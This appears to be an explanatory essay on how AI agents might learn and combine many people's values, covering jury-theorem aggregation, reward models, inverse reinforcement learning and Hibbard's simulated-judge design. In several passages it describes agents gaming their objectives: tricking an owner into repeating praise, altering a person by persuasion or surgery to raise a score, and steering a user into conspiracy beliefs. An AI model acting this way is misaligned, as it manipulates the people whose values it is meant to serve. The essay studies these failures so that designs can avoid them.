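A simpler design would give the drone one utility function, equal to 1 if the sandwich reaches Ana, and treat her location as an ordinary unknown fact. Every value learner can similarly be described with a single utility function, because the inner sum depends only on $h$ and is therefore a utility function over histories, of the kind Wyeth and Hutter study. Designers still have to fix the rule $P(U\mid h)$ in advance, but not the values themselves.

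*Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares a value learner with a reward maximiser. If an owner calls some of the agent's actions "friendly", a reward maximiser might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else, so tricking the owner into repeating it would only make that evidence less reliable. This protection depends on a sound rule for learning from evidence, since an agent with a poor rule may manipulate its own learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses this problem.

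In Bostrom's version, the agent has a prior over possible worlds and, for each world, a prior over the correct values. Designers must therefore define "correct". One proposal in the guide is to use whatever value function a particular simulated person would report if given a large amount of computing power. This definition gives a definite answer even if there are no moral truths, but the answer depends on whom the designers simulate. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the target as a utility function that captures "what humans care about", which also assumes that a single function can capture it.

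### One sum, two meanings

Ana's utilities for the valley were 1 for farms, 0.7 for a nature reserve and 0 for a reservoir. Suppose Ben's are 0.2, 1 and 0, and assume for now that the two scales are comparable. If Ana's function has a fixed probability of 0.6 and Ben's has 0.4, the expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for farms and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82 for the reserve, so the agent chooses the reserve.

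The 0.6 in this calculation could be a weight rather than a probability. Designers who know exactly what Ana and Ben want, and decide to give Ana 60 per cent of the weight, would write the same sum. A group's objective also has this form in Harsanyi's theorem. As long as the numbers stay fixed, an agent that treats 0.6 as a probability and one that treats it as a weight make the same choices.

The two readings of 0.6 differ once the agent can gather evidence. If 0.6 is the probability that Ana's function is the right one, the agent would give up as much as 0.18 in utility to find out whether it is, because it could then choose correctly between farms and the reserve and get 1 in either case. If 0.6 is Ana's share of the weight, the agent has nothing to find out. It already knows that Ana wants farms and the other person wants a reserve, and further study of their wishes should not reduce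 either person's share.

### How a 60/40 split becomes near certainty

In an example with invented numbers, a hundred people answer a question about the valley, and 60 favour Ana's function, A, while 40 favour Ben's, B. The agent assumes exactly one of the functions is right, gives them equal prior probabilities, and treats each answer as an independent report that is right 60 per cent of the time.

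An answer for A is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if A is right as if B is right, so each answer for A multiplies the odds for A by 1.5 and each answer for B divides them by the same amount. Forty answers on each side cancel and 20 for A remain, which puts the odds at $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325 to 1. Ben's function has a probability of 0.03 per cent, although 40 of the 100 people support it.

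List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the general rule from Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of juries. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a majority with a margin of $m$ votes multiplies the odds that it is right by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$. For a given $p$, only the margin matters, so a vote of 510 to 490 is as strong as one of 20 to 0. If $p = 0.6$ and a thousand people divide 60/40, the vote multiplies the odds by about $10^{35}$.

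The agent now chooses farms, worth almost 1, over the reserve, worth 0.70. It would choose the reserve only if each of Ben's supporters lost about 1,000 from farms, on a scale where each of Ana's supporters gains 0.3 from them.

More careful assumptions make the agent less confident, but they do not protect the minority. Romeijn and Atkinson's *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (2009) treats the accuracy of the answers as unknown, with every value between one half and 1 equally likely at the start. By its formula, the 60/40 split still makes A about 98 per cent probable. Independence is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people share evidence, language and ways of thinking, so their errors tend to go together. Suppose the hundred people live in ten households and everyone copies one member of their own household.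 The agent has only ten independent answers, six to four, and the odds for A fall to 2.25 to 1. The probability of Ben's function rises to 31 per cent, but only because the agent has less evidence, and it would fall again if more households answered.

Developers of language models use a related method when they train a single reward model on many people's comparisons. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that current training averages preferences and treats disagreement as noise, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can also come from ambiguity or from real differences in values. The usual statistical model converts the difference between two outputs' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer one output and 40% prefer the other, the fitted difference is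 $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, however many people answer. The reward model therefore continues to reflect the minority's share as the data grow, but a system that simply maximises the reward picks the majority's output every time.

With more than two options, this kind of training can also overrule a majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, with enough data, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with a random alternative. Suppose Ben's 40 supporters ranked farms last, below the reservoir, while Ana's 60 kept her order. Farms would win 60 per cent of comparisons with either alternative. The reserve would win 40 per cent of comparisons with farms and all comparisons with the reservoir, averaging 70 per cent, so it would come first even though 60 people preferred farms. *Open Problems in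 Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of this result and of the opposite one, in which averaging smooths away rare but important preferences.

### One function per person

The repair is to give each person a separate function and a separate weight:

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_U P_i(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

$P_i(U\mid h)$ is now the probability that $U$ is person $i$'s utility function. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and evidence about what people want does not change them.

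Suppose everyone has equal weight and each answer has a 90 per cent chance of matching that person's values. If the agent treats the people as independent, with equal priors for A and B, function A gets a total weight of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Further questions make the agent more certain of each person's values. If the original answers were all accurate, the total rises to 0.60 but no further.

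| Assumption | Weight on A | Weight on B | Farms | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true function, before any answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| One true function, after 100 answers | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| One function per person, after 100 answers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| One function per person, all values known | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

A chatbot with a separate model of each user can give each one a different answer, but the valley can have only one future, so the agent also needs the weights, which the repair does not supply. The agent chooses farms over the reserve if Ana's side has more than 8/11 (about 73 per cent) of the total weight. If everyone has equal weight, her side has 60 per cent and the agent chooses the reserve. If the weights follow land ownership and her 60 supporters own 80 per cent of the land, it chooses farms. The agent cannot learn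 which weighting to use from people's answers about their own values. The designers could have it assign each weighting a probability of one half, but that amounts to giving Ana's side 70 per cent, and they would have to defend that weighting too.

Isaac Levi suggested a way for a single person whose values conflict to postpone the choice. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, explain that Levi keeps every weighting open and rejects only the options that are not best under any of them. In the valley, this rejects the reservoir and leaves farms and the reserve. Levi would then apply further values to the remaining options. The resulting choices need not fit any utility function, so an agent that followed Levi's rule would no longer be an expected-utility maximiser like AIXI.

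### The realist's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims report facts and that some of those claims are true. If there is a fact about what should happen to the valley, Ben's 40 supporters may be mistaken, and giving them 40 per cent of the weight would then build their mistake into the goal. The encyclopedia's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists causes of error that realists propose, including false beliefs about consequences, self-interest, prejudice and too little reflection. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sociopaths or sadists. If every person's utility function gets a weight, a sadist's does too unless the designers exclude it.

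The inference from a 60/40 vote to odds of 3,325 to 1 requires both that a moral truth exists and that people's answers are right more often than wrong. If each person were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same vote would give odds of 3,325 to 1 for B. An agent can check weather forecasters against the weather, but it has no agreed record of correct moral answers. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our moral judgement to promote cooperation and survival, so any match with moral truth would be a coincidence. Some realists reply that cooperation may really be valuable, which would make the match less surprising. The agent needs an estimate of people's accuracy before it can learn anything from the vote, and this dispute is partly about what that estimate should be.

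Anti-realists read the prior differently. Non-cognitivists think moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts, so on their view "the probability that A is the right function" does not refer to anything. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to report facts, but none is true. Dewey's formula has an odd consequence if an agent takes error theory seriously. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that no function is right and counts every outcome as 0 in that case. That possibility adds nothing to the value of any option, so the remaining 5 per cent determines every choice. The agent behaves exactly like a convinced realist unless its designers specify what it should do if no function is right.

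### What the prior would have to contain

To distinguish error from a real difference in values, the agent needs hypotheses of both kinds. Under a common-truth hypothesis, everyone's answers are more or less accurate reports of one utility function. Under a personal hypothesis, each person's answers report that person's own function. The prior also needs hypotheses that mix the two, because moral realism requires only that some moral truths are objective, as Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*. There might be a common truth about whether it is acceptable to flood an inhabited village, but none about whether orchards are better than reed beds. Each personal hypothesis must also assign weights to people's functions, because the agent will have to act if that hypothesis is true.

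Let $q$ be the agent's probability that there is a common truth about the valley. If there is one, the 100 answers favour farms by about 0.30. If there is none and everyone has equal weight, the reserve is better by 0.14. The agent therefore chooses farms whenever $q$ is above about 0.32.

Counting answers gives little evidence about $q$, because people who are right 60 per cent of the time about a common truth produce the same split as people whose values divide 60/40. Asking everyone again helps a little. If mistakes are random slips, a person gives the same answer twice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). People who know their own values will nearly always repeat their answer, but so will people whose view of a common truth is distorted by a lasting prejudice.

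A better test is to remove a suspected cause of error and see whether the answers change. If Ben's supporters switch sides after reading an engineer's report, their objection was about facts. Other disputes may disappear when people describe the options in more detail. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, until they realise that she wants the seeds and he wants the zest. Their values were compatible, and neither was mistaken about a common truth. An agent whose pool contains only functions over "orange to the arborist" and "orange to the baker" could not represent giving her the seeds and him the zest.

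Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist under ideal conditions for inquiry. The evidence that such disagreements exist is thin. In the 1950s Richard Brandt studied the Hopi people and found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he thought differences in factual belief could not explain. John Doris and colleagues argue similarly about the "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults. Critics reply that such differences might not survive systematic reflection. The *Moral Disagreement* entry suggests that confident estimates are premature, partly because philosophers do not agree on which influences count as errors. Some treat strong emotion as a distortion, while others think it can help people see what matters. The agent's prior has to include a position on this question, because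 that position determines how much an angry answer from one of Ben's supporters counts as evidence about a common truth.

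## Inferring each person's values from behaviour

An agent that keeps a separate utility function for each person needs evidence about each of them, and the most plentiful evidence is their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals, since a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of actions does.

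Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that only has to imitate someone can use any reward function that helps it do so. An agent that acts on Ben's behalf, however, needs the values he actually has.

### From choices to utilities

People do not always choose what they like best, so most methods assume that they choose better options more often. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person with utility function $U$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

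$$P(a\mid s,U)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_U(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_U(s,a)$ is the total utility the person can expect after taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action, from random choice at $\beta=0$ to nearly always optimal choice at very high values. Bayes' theorem then turns the probability of an action given a utility function into the probability of a utility function given the person's actions.

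Ben's utilities are 0.2 for farms, 1 for a reserve and 0 for a reservoir, and Ana's are 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose the agent does not know which of these two sets is Ben's. Every year he donates to one of three campaigns, and $\beta$ is 3.

| If Ben's utilities are | Farms | Reserve | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 (Ana's) | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.2, 1, 0 (his own) | 8% | 88% | 4% |

If the agent starts at even odds, one donation to the reserve raises the probability of Ben's own function to 76 per cent, and a second raises it to 91 per cent. If he gives to farms in the third year, the probability falls to 53 per cent.

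The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta=10$, the same three donations leave Ben's own function with a probability of 14 per cent, because the model assigns almost no probability to someone with his values donating to farms. An agent that overestimates people's reliability can therefore draw a confident conclusion from one mistake.

### Versions for universal agents

*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. According to Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review*, a survey of theories of human values, the framework uses Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction behind AIXI. The method looks for the simplest pair of programs that reproduces the person's actions, one encoding the reward function and the other encoding the agent who pursues it.

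For example, a 300-bit reward program with a 500-bit agent program might explain Ben's behaviour just as well as a 100-bit reward program with a 750-bit agent program. The totals are 800 and 850 bits, so a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours the 800-bit pair by a factor of $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$.

Sezener wanted to avoid the assumptions of standard methods, such as a fixed reward function, an unchanging environment and near-optimal behaviour. These assumptions are reasonable for teaching a robot to grasp things but unrealistic for inferring human values. Turchin and Denkenberger object that Sezener's method treats behaviour as the only evidence of values, ignores contradictions within a person, and cannot run on any computer. They also object to its assumption that the reward function and the agent are both simple.

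Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, start from AIXI, which can form hypotheses about a world with people in it but has no way to adopt their values. They give every hypothesis a fixed format, with one program for the surroundings and one for each other agent, along with the percepts and actions the hypothesis attributes to that agent. With no other agents, the format reduces to ordinary AIXI.

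The agent detects other agents by comparing description lengths. A hypothesis with a second agent is longer at first because it must specify that agent's goals and way of learning, but it can explain events that a one-agent hypothesis treats as random. If specifying the second agent takes 2,000 extra bits but shortens the description of events by half a bit per cycle, the two-agent description becomes the shorter one after 4,000 cycles. In Potapov and Rodionov's simulations, the two-agent description became shorter after enough cycles.

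They then tested whether one agent could serve a second agent whose actions and rewards it could not see. The first agent repeated one action in a given state for some time, counted how often the world returned to that state, and treated a higher frequency as a sign that the second agent wanted that action. The second agent earned almost as much reward as when the first agent received the second agent's rewards directly.

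The simulation contained only one other agent, which followed a standard learning algorithm. Frequent visits can also reflect a lack of alternatives, as with commuters who sit in the same traffic jam every morning. Potapov and Rodionov leave open how to combine several agents' values and what should count as an agent. They also ask whether an empathic agent might model the universe as an agent and adopt its goals.

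### Finding people inside a physical world

Both designs treat a person as a separate program with inputs and outputs. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) starts from physics alone. Its worlds are cellular automata, in which cells change state according to a fixed rule. A "structure" is any pattern on a finite set of cells at a given time, and the model does not specify which structures are people.

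To find a structure's preferences, Oesterheld asks what someone would have wanted if they had chosen to put that structure there:

$$P(u\mid str)=\frac{P(str\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str)}$$

$P(u)$ is higher for simpler utility functions. $P(str\mid u)$ is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with utility function $u$ would pick this structure. For a given $u$, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible structures in the same place, so each structure has a low probability when many serve the goal equally well.

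A beaver's dam increases entropy and keeps a pond at a steady depth, so either could be the beaver's goal. Almost any arrangement of matter increases entropy, so a beaver with that goal might build any of a million structures. If only a thousand of them would keep the pond steady, the dam is a thousand times as probable under the pond goal as under the entropy goal. The beaver therefore counts as wanting a pond, unless the pond goal is much more complex.

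The quantity to maximise is the sum over all times, structures and utility functions:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{str}\sum_u P(u\mid str)\,u(h)$$

Nobody has to list the principals. Oesterheld expects a stone to get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which do not affect any decision. Each structure has its own distribution over utility functions, so evidence about Ben does not reduce Ana's share.

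The formula does determine how much each person counts, though, in odd ways. Ben's brain, Ben's whole body and Ben together with his chair are different structures, and each adds a term. Someone who lives twice as long adds about twice as many terms. Oesterheld notes that $u$ and $2u$ represent the same preferences although $2u$ has twice the influence on the sum, but he sets this aside. He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that nobody can check because the formula is incomputable. Applying it to the real world would require complete information about every particle.

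### Different values, same behaviour

A function that gives every outcome the same utility makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a person does. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data.

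One kind of ambiguity comes from actions with uncertain results. Ana's utilities for the dam were 10 if it works and −90 if it bursts, so at a 5 per cent risk of a burst, her expected utility from building it is 5. A function that assigns 5 to the dam whether or not it bursts predicts the same choices at that risk. If the agent learns that function and then considers a dam with a 20 per cent risk of bursting, it still expects 5 and builds, although Ana's expected utility is −10.

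Another kind is "potential shaping". It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied at each step. Over any course of action, the discounted additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state.

For instance, Ben walks from home to a café and then to the river, where the walk ends. He cares only about reaching the river, which is worth 1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the walk is worth 0.9. A shaped function gives him 4.5 for reaching the café, −4 for going on to the river and −0.5 for each further step he spends in the café. The walk is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, and staying in the café forever is worth 0, as under his real values. But if the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.5,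 the walk to the river is worth 2.5 under the shaped function and staying in the café forever is worth 4, so the agent would keep Ben in the café.

Watching people in varied circumstances reduces the ambiguity. If the agent can measure how strongly Ana favours or opposes dams with burst risks of 5 and 20 per cent, it has two equations in two unknowns and can solve them to get 10 and −90. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently different environments carries over to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

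Skalse and colleagues also note that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining function leads to the same result in the intended use. That condition is harder to meet when the agent serves several people. The Boltzmann model depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $U$, so it predicts the same behaviour from a careful person with mild preferences as from a careless person with strong ones. An agent that serves one person can ignore the difference, but when an agent adds up several people's utilities, the scale of each person's $U$ affects how much that person counts.

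All these results assume that the agent has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely right. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found otherwise. A 2021 study they cite found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduced them.

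People's beliefs are also unknown, and Ben may have voted against the dam only because of how he estimated the risk. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that existing methods generally take information about the environment as given, and that none infers a person's whole mental state from behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

An agent might try to learn both what people want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an agent cannot separate the two by observing behaviour, even if it prefers simple explanations. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair is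 compatible with the person if $p(R)$ is what the person does.

Suppose Ben always votes against dams. All of these pairs are compatible with his behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Fairly sensible, with ordinary human biases | High for a wild river |
| Produces Ben's actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ben actually does, 0 otherwise |
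| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ben actually does, 0 otherwise |
| Treats each reward function as its negative, then plans as in the top row | Low for a wild river |

The argument has five steps:

1. Assume the agent already knows what Ben would do in every possible situation, so that further observation adds nothing.
2. Any reward function at all is compatible with this behaviour, because some planner ignores its input and outputs exactly what Ben does.
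3. A preference for short programs does not remove the degenerate pairs in the three middle rows. Take the shortest compatible pair. Running it gives Ben's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three. None of them can therefore be much longer than the shortest pair.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer. It has to specify where Ben makes mistakes and how large they are. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
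5. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few bits, so simplicity cannot even distinguish Ben's values from their opposite.

If the reasonable pair is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of about $10^{301}$. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change that ratio. Averaging over the pairs does not solve the problem. If a reward function and its negative have equal weight, they cancel and Ben has no influence on what the agent does, and if the negative is slightly simpler, it gets more weight and the agent works against him.

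Children provide a real example of the reversed pair. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they will get the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and get the two. An observer who assumed they choose well would conclude that they want fewer treats.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the third and fifth steps for programming languages in which the conversions are short. The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and by the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule for separating values from errors. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-bit description, but only if they already knew which pair that was. Counting running time as well as program length does not fix the method, and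 neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

The result applies directly to Sezener's search for the simplest pair. Oesterheld's formula and the Boltzmann model avoid it by assuming that people are approximately rational, but they therefore treat systematic mistakes as values.

### What has to be assumed

People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions" and propose building a minimal set of them into the agent to help it learn people's values. Armstrong has suggested treating regret as evidence of what people really value. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a disorder could make someone regret every choice, in which case their regret would reveal nothing about their values.

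Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has inferred from the cards that her opponent, Bob, probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. An observer could distinguish them by her reasoning, provided the observer could tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

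In 2019 Armstrong outlined a programme that starts from partial preferences, the limited comparisons that people make in their own mental models, such as imagining a river without fish and finding it worse. As Turchin and Denkenberger summarise it, the agent identifies a person's preferences, synthesises them into a utility function, and checks that the result is not terribly wrong. The synthesis has to deal with contradictions. In one of Armstrong's examples, a person does not want to live past a hundred but will predictably want, every year, to live another year. Different ways of resolving such contradictions would produce different utility functions, and the aim is to find an adequate one.

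Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, conjectures that there is a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality in which human values are well defined. If she is right, the reasonable pair may be much shorter than Mindermann and Armstrong expect, which would undermine their fourth step. But the reversed pair would still be almost as short.

When the agent has several principals, they can disagree about the normative assumptions too. Mindermann and Armstrong cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles. Ana may see Ben's attachment to the river as sentimental, while he may see her interest in farms as short-sighted. If the designers build either view into the agent, it will discount part of what Ana or Ben wants before anyone combines their utility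 functions.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how far people's explanations of their own choices can be trusted. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

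Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, or in no more than 26 per cent counting swaps they reported noticing later. In the other trials they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found a similar effect for moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. Their paper survey secretly reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

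These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that had nothing to do with it, but not that the original choices were arbitrary. An agent that accepts every explanation as a report of someone's values would learn some values that the person made up on the spot.

### When the data come from several people

Pooling people's behaviour can produce a utility function that nobody has. Suppose 60 people share Ana's utilities and 40 share Ben's, and all of them donate according to the Boltzmann model with $\beta=3$. Farms then receive 44 per cent of the donations, the reserve 52 per cent and the reservoir 4 per cent. If the agent fits one utility function to these totals, with the reservoir at 0, it gets 0.82 for farms and 0.87 for the reserve. Unlike anyone in the valley, a person with these utilities would hardly care which of the two gets built.

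The agent can also mistake disagreement for noise. Suppose 60 of the hundred people choose farms and 40 choose the reserve. An agent that assumes they all share Ana's utilities can fit this split exactly by lowering $\beta$ to 1.35. It then concludes that everyone wants farms and that the 40 people who chose the reserve did so carelessly.

The agent can detect this error by observing repeated choices by the same people. Suppose everyone chooses ten times. If the differences are only noise, a given person has about a 0.2 per cent chance of picking farms at most once, so the agent should expect nobody among the hundred to do so. If instead 40 people have Ben's utilities and $\beta$ is 3, about 32 of them will pick farms at most once. The agent therefore needs to know who made each choice, as well as the totals.

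*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies how to learn reward functions from several demonstrators who all perform imperfectly. For each demonstrator, the method takes a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best and keeps the reward functions under which they stay within that limit. The paper proves two guarantees that such data can recover the rewards under which an ideal demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. One requires behaviour close to the ideal, and the other requires the demonstrators to cover enough of the possible situations.

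The method suits people of varying skill who pursue the same goal, but it can mislead if they want different things. Suppose Ana chooses farms, Ben chooses the reserve, and the limit for each is 0.3. The method keeps Ana's utilities because, under them, Ben's choice is exactly 0.3 worse than hers, so he looks like someone who shares her values and chose slightly badly. If the limit is 0.2, the method rules out both people's true utilities. The remaining functions all rate farms and the reserve within 0.2 of each other, like the pooled function, which matched nobody's values.

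Learning a separate function for each person avoids this but requires a lot of data about everyone. A compromise is to sort people into groups and learn one function for each group. The probability of person $i$'s behaviour is then

$$P(\text{data}_i)=\sum_k \pi_k\,P(\text{data}_i\mid U_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$. Someone who picks the reserve nine times out of ten almost certainly belongs to Ben's group, so the agent can use what it has learned from the other members to predict that person's choices elsewhere.

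Grouping misrepresents people who fit no group. Suppose Cleo has no preference between farms and the reserve and picks each five times. If the agent knows only Ana's and Ben's groups, it puts the odds at about 213 to 1 that she belongs to Ana's. A group for people like her would correct this, but the agent has to observe enough of them to infer that the group exists.

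## Asking learned models of people to judge possible futures

Every method of inferring values from behaviour needs an assumption about how people choose. Asking people what they value would partly avoid this, but an agent like AIXI compares far more futures than anyone could judge in a lifetime. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proposed asking simulated people instead, and his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) developed the proposal into the most detailed design so far for a utility function drawn from many people's values.

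Hibbard doubts that people can write their values down as rules, and cites the choice-blindness experiments. Translation software improved when it learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules, and he expects the same for values. His agent has to predict how Ben would reply to a question. Because the reply is behaviour, the agent can learn to predict it without separating Ben's values from his mistakes. However, the design then treats any mistakes in the reply as part of Ben's values.

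### A first stage that learns but does not act

Learning people's values takes a powerful system, and a powerful system that lacks those values is dangerous. Hibbard therefore splits the work between two agents. The first only learns. It observes people for a period that the designers set, and then reports the program that best explains the record:

$$q_m=\arg\max_q P(h_m\mid q)\,\varphi(q)$$

Here $h_m$ is the record and $\varphi(q)$ is a prior that favours short programs. The record has to include some actions by an agent, or the model could not predict how people respond to an agent. Separate "surrogate" agents supply these actions. Each surrogate talks with only one person and never with another surrogate, so none of them builds a model of society.

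The 2012 paper proves that the search for the best program is finite. One program lists the recorded observations. If it is $n$ bits long, it scores $4^{-n}$, because it fits the record perfectly and the paper's prior for a program of that length is $4^{-n}$. Any longer program has a lower prior and, even with a perfect fit, a lower score, so the agent only has to try programs of up to $n$ bits. For a one-megabyte record, that can still mean more than $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ programs, so a real system would have to approximate.

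Hibbard also proves that the first agent reports its model accurately and does nothing else. The quantity it maximises depends only on a record that is complete before the agent reports, so no report can increase that quantity. The agent makes no predictions about what people will do with the model.

The proof holds for the agent as defined, but it leaves out two risks. Hibbard assumes the surrogates are already safe and about as capable as people, so the designers need many safe agents before they can build this one. The finished model is also dangerous if misused. His book opens with an imagined company, Omniscience, whose AI has a detailed model of society and an instruction to maximise profits.

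### How a simulated person scores a future

The second agent acts in the world, and it uses the model $q_m$ to compute its utility function. Let $v_d(x,f)$ be the score between 0 and 1 that person $d$, as they are at moment $x$, gives to a possible future $f$. In the simplest version, the people inside a future judge their own recent experience:

$$v_d(f,f)=\frac{\sum_r P(r\mid f)\,w(r)}{\sum_r P(r\mid f)}$$

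Each $r$ is a possible conversation that ends in an answer within a time limit, $P(r\mid f)$ is its probability in the model, and $w(r)$ is the answer. Suppose the simulated Ben, living beside a restored river, answers 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. His score is (0.54 + 0.21)/0.9, or about 0.83.

The agent then averages the scores of all $n$ people on its list:

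$$U(x,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_d v_d(x,f)$$

The limits of 0 and 1 also roughly put different people on one scale. The agent weights each possible course of hidden events by its probability, as in Hibbard's earlier model-based utility functions.

If the people inside each future are its judges, the agent can raise the score by changing the people. If Ana's and Ben's scores match their earlier utilities, farms average 0.6 and the reserve 0.85. But if the agent can build farms and then alter Ben, by persuasion or brain surgery, until he gives them 1 as Ana does, the average rises to 1. Hibbard prevents this by taking the scores from people as they are now:

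$$u(h_m,h')=u(h_m,h_m,h')$$

The function on the right has three inputs: the record the agent learned its model from, the moment when it consults the judges, and the future history they judge. Using $h_m$ for the second input makes today's people the judges. Today's Ben might give only 0.1 to a future with farms and an altered Ben. The average for that future would then be 0.55, and the agent would choose the reserve.

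The agent consults today's Ben by running two copies of the model. One simulates the future, and the other contains Ben as he is now. The agent passes sights and sounds from the future to the simulated Ben, who looks around until he gives that future a numerical rating. Hibbard concedes that seeing a future is different from living in it. For example, someone touring the valley might not notice that its inhabitants are in constant pain.

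### Keeping the values up to date

A utility function that kept using the judges from its first year would eventually serve people who no longer exist. Hibbard compares this to a present-day world "run according to human prejudices of past centuries". He therefore wants the agent to relearn its model and everyone's scores regularly, perhaps at every step.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the choice between present and future values. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the initial exposure counts as −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. A system that judges each moment by Bob's values at that moment converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that keeps using the values it first learned leaves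 him alone if it learned them before he became a believer. If he already was one, it keeps him one and draws him back if he drifts away. Relearning his values may not help, because Bob the believer will again ask for conspiracy theories.

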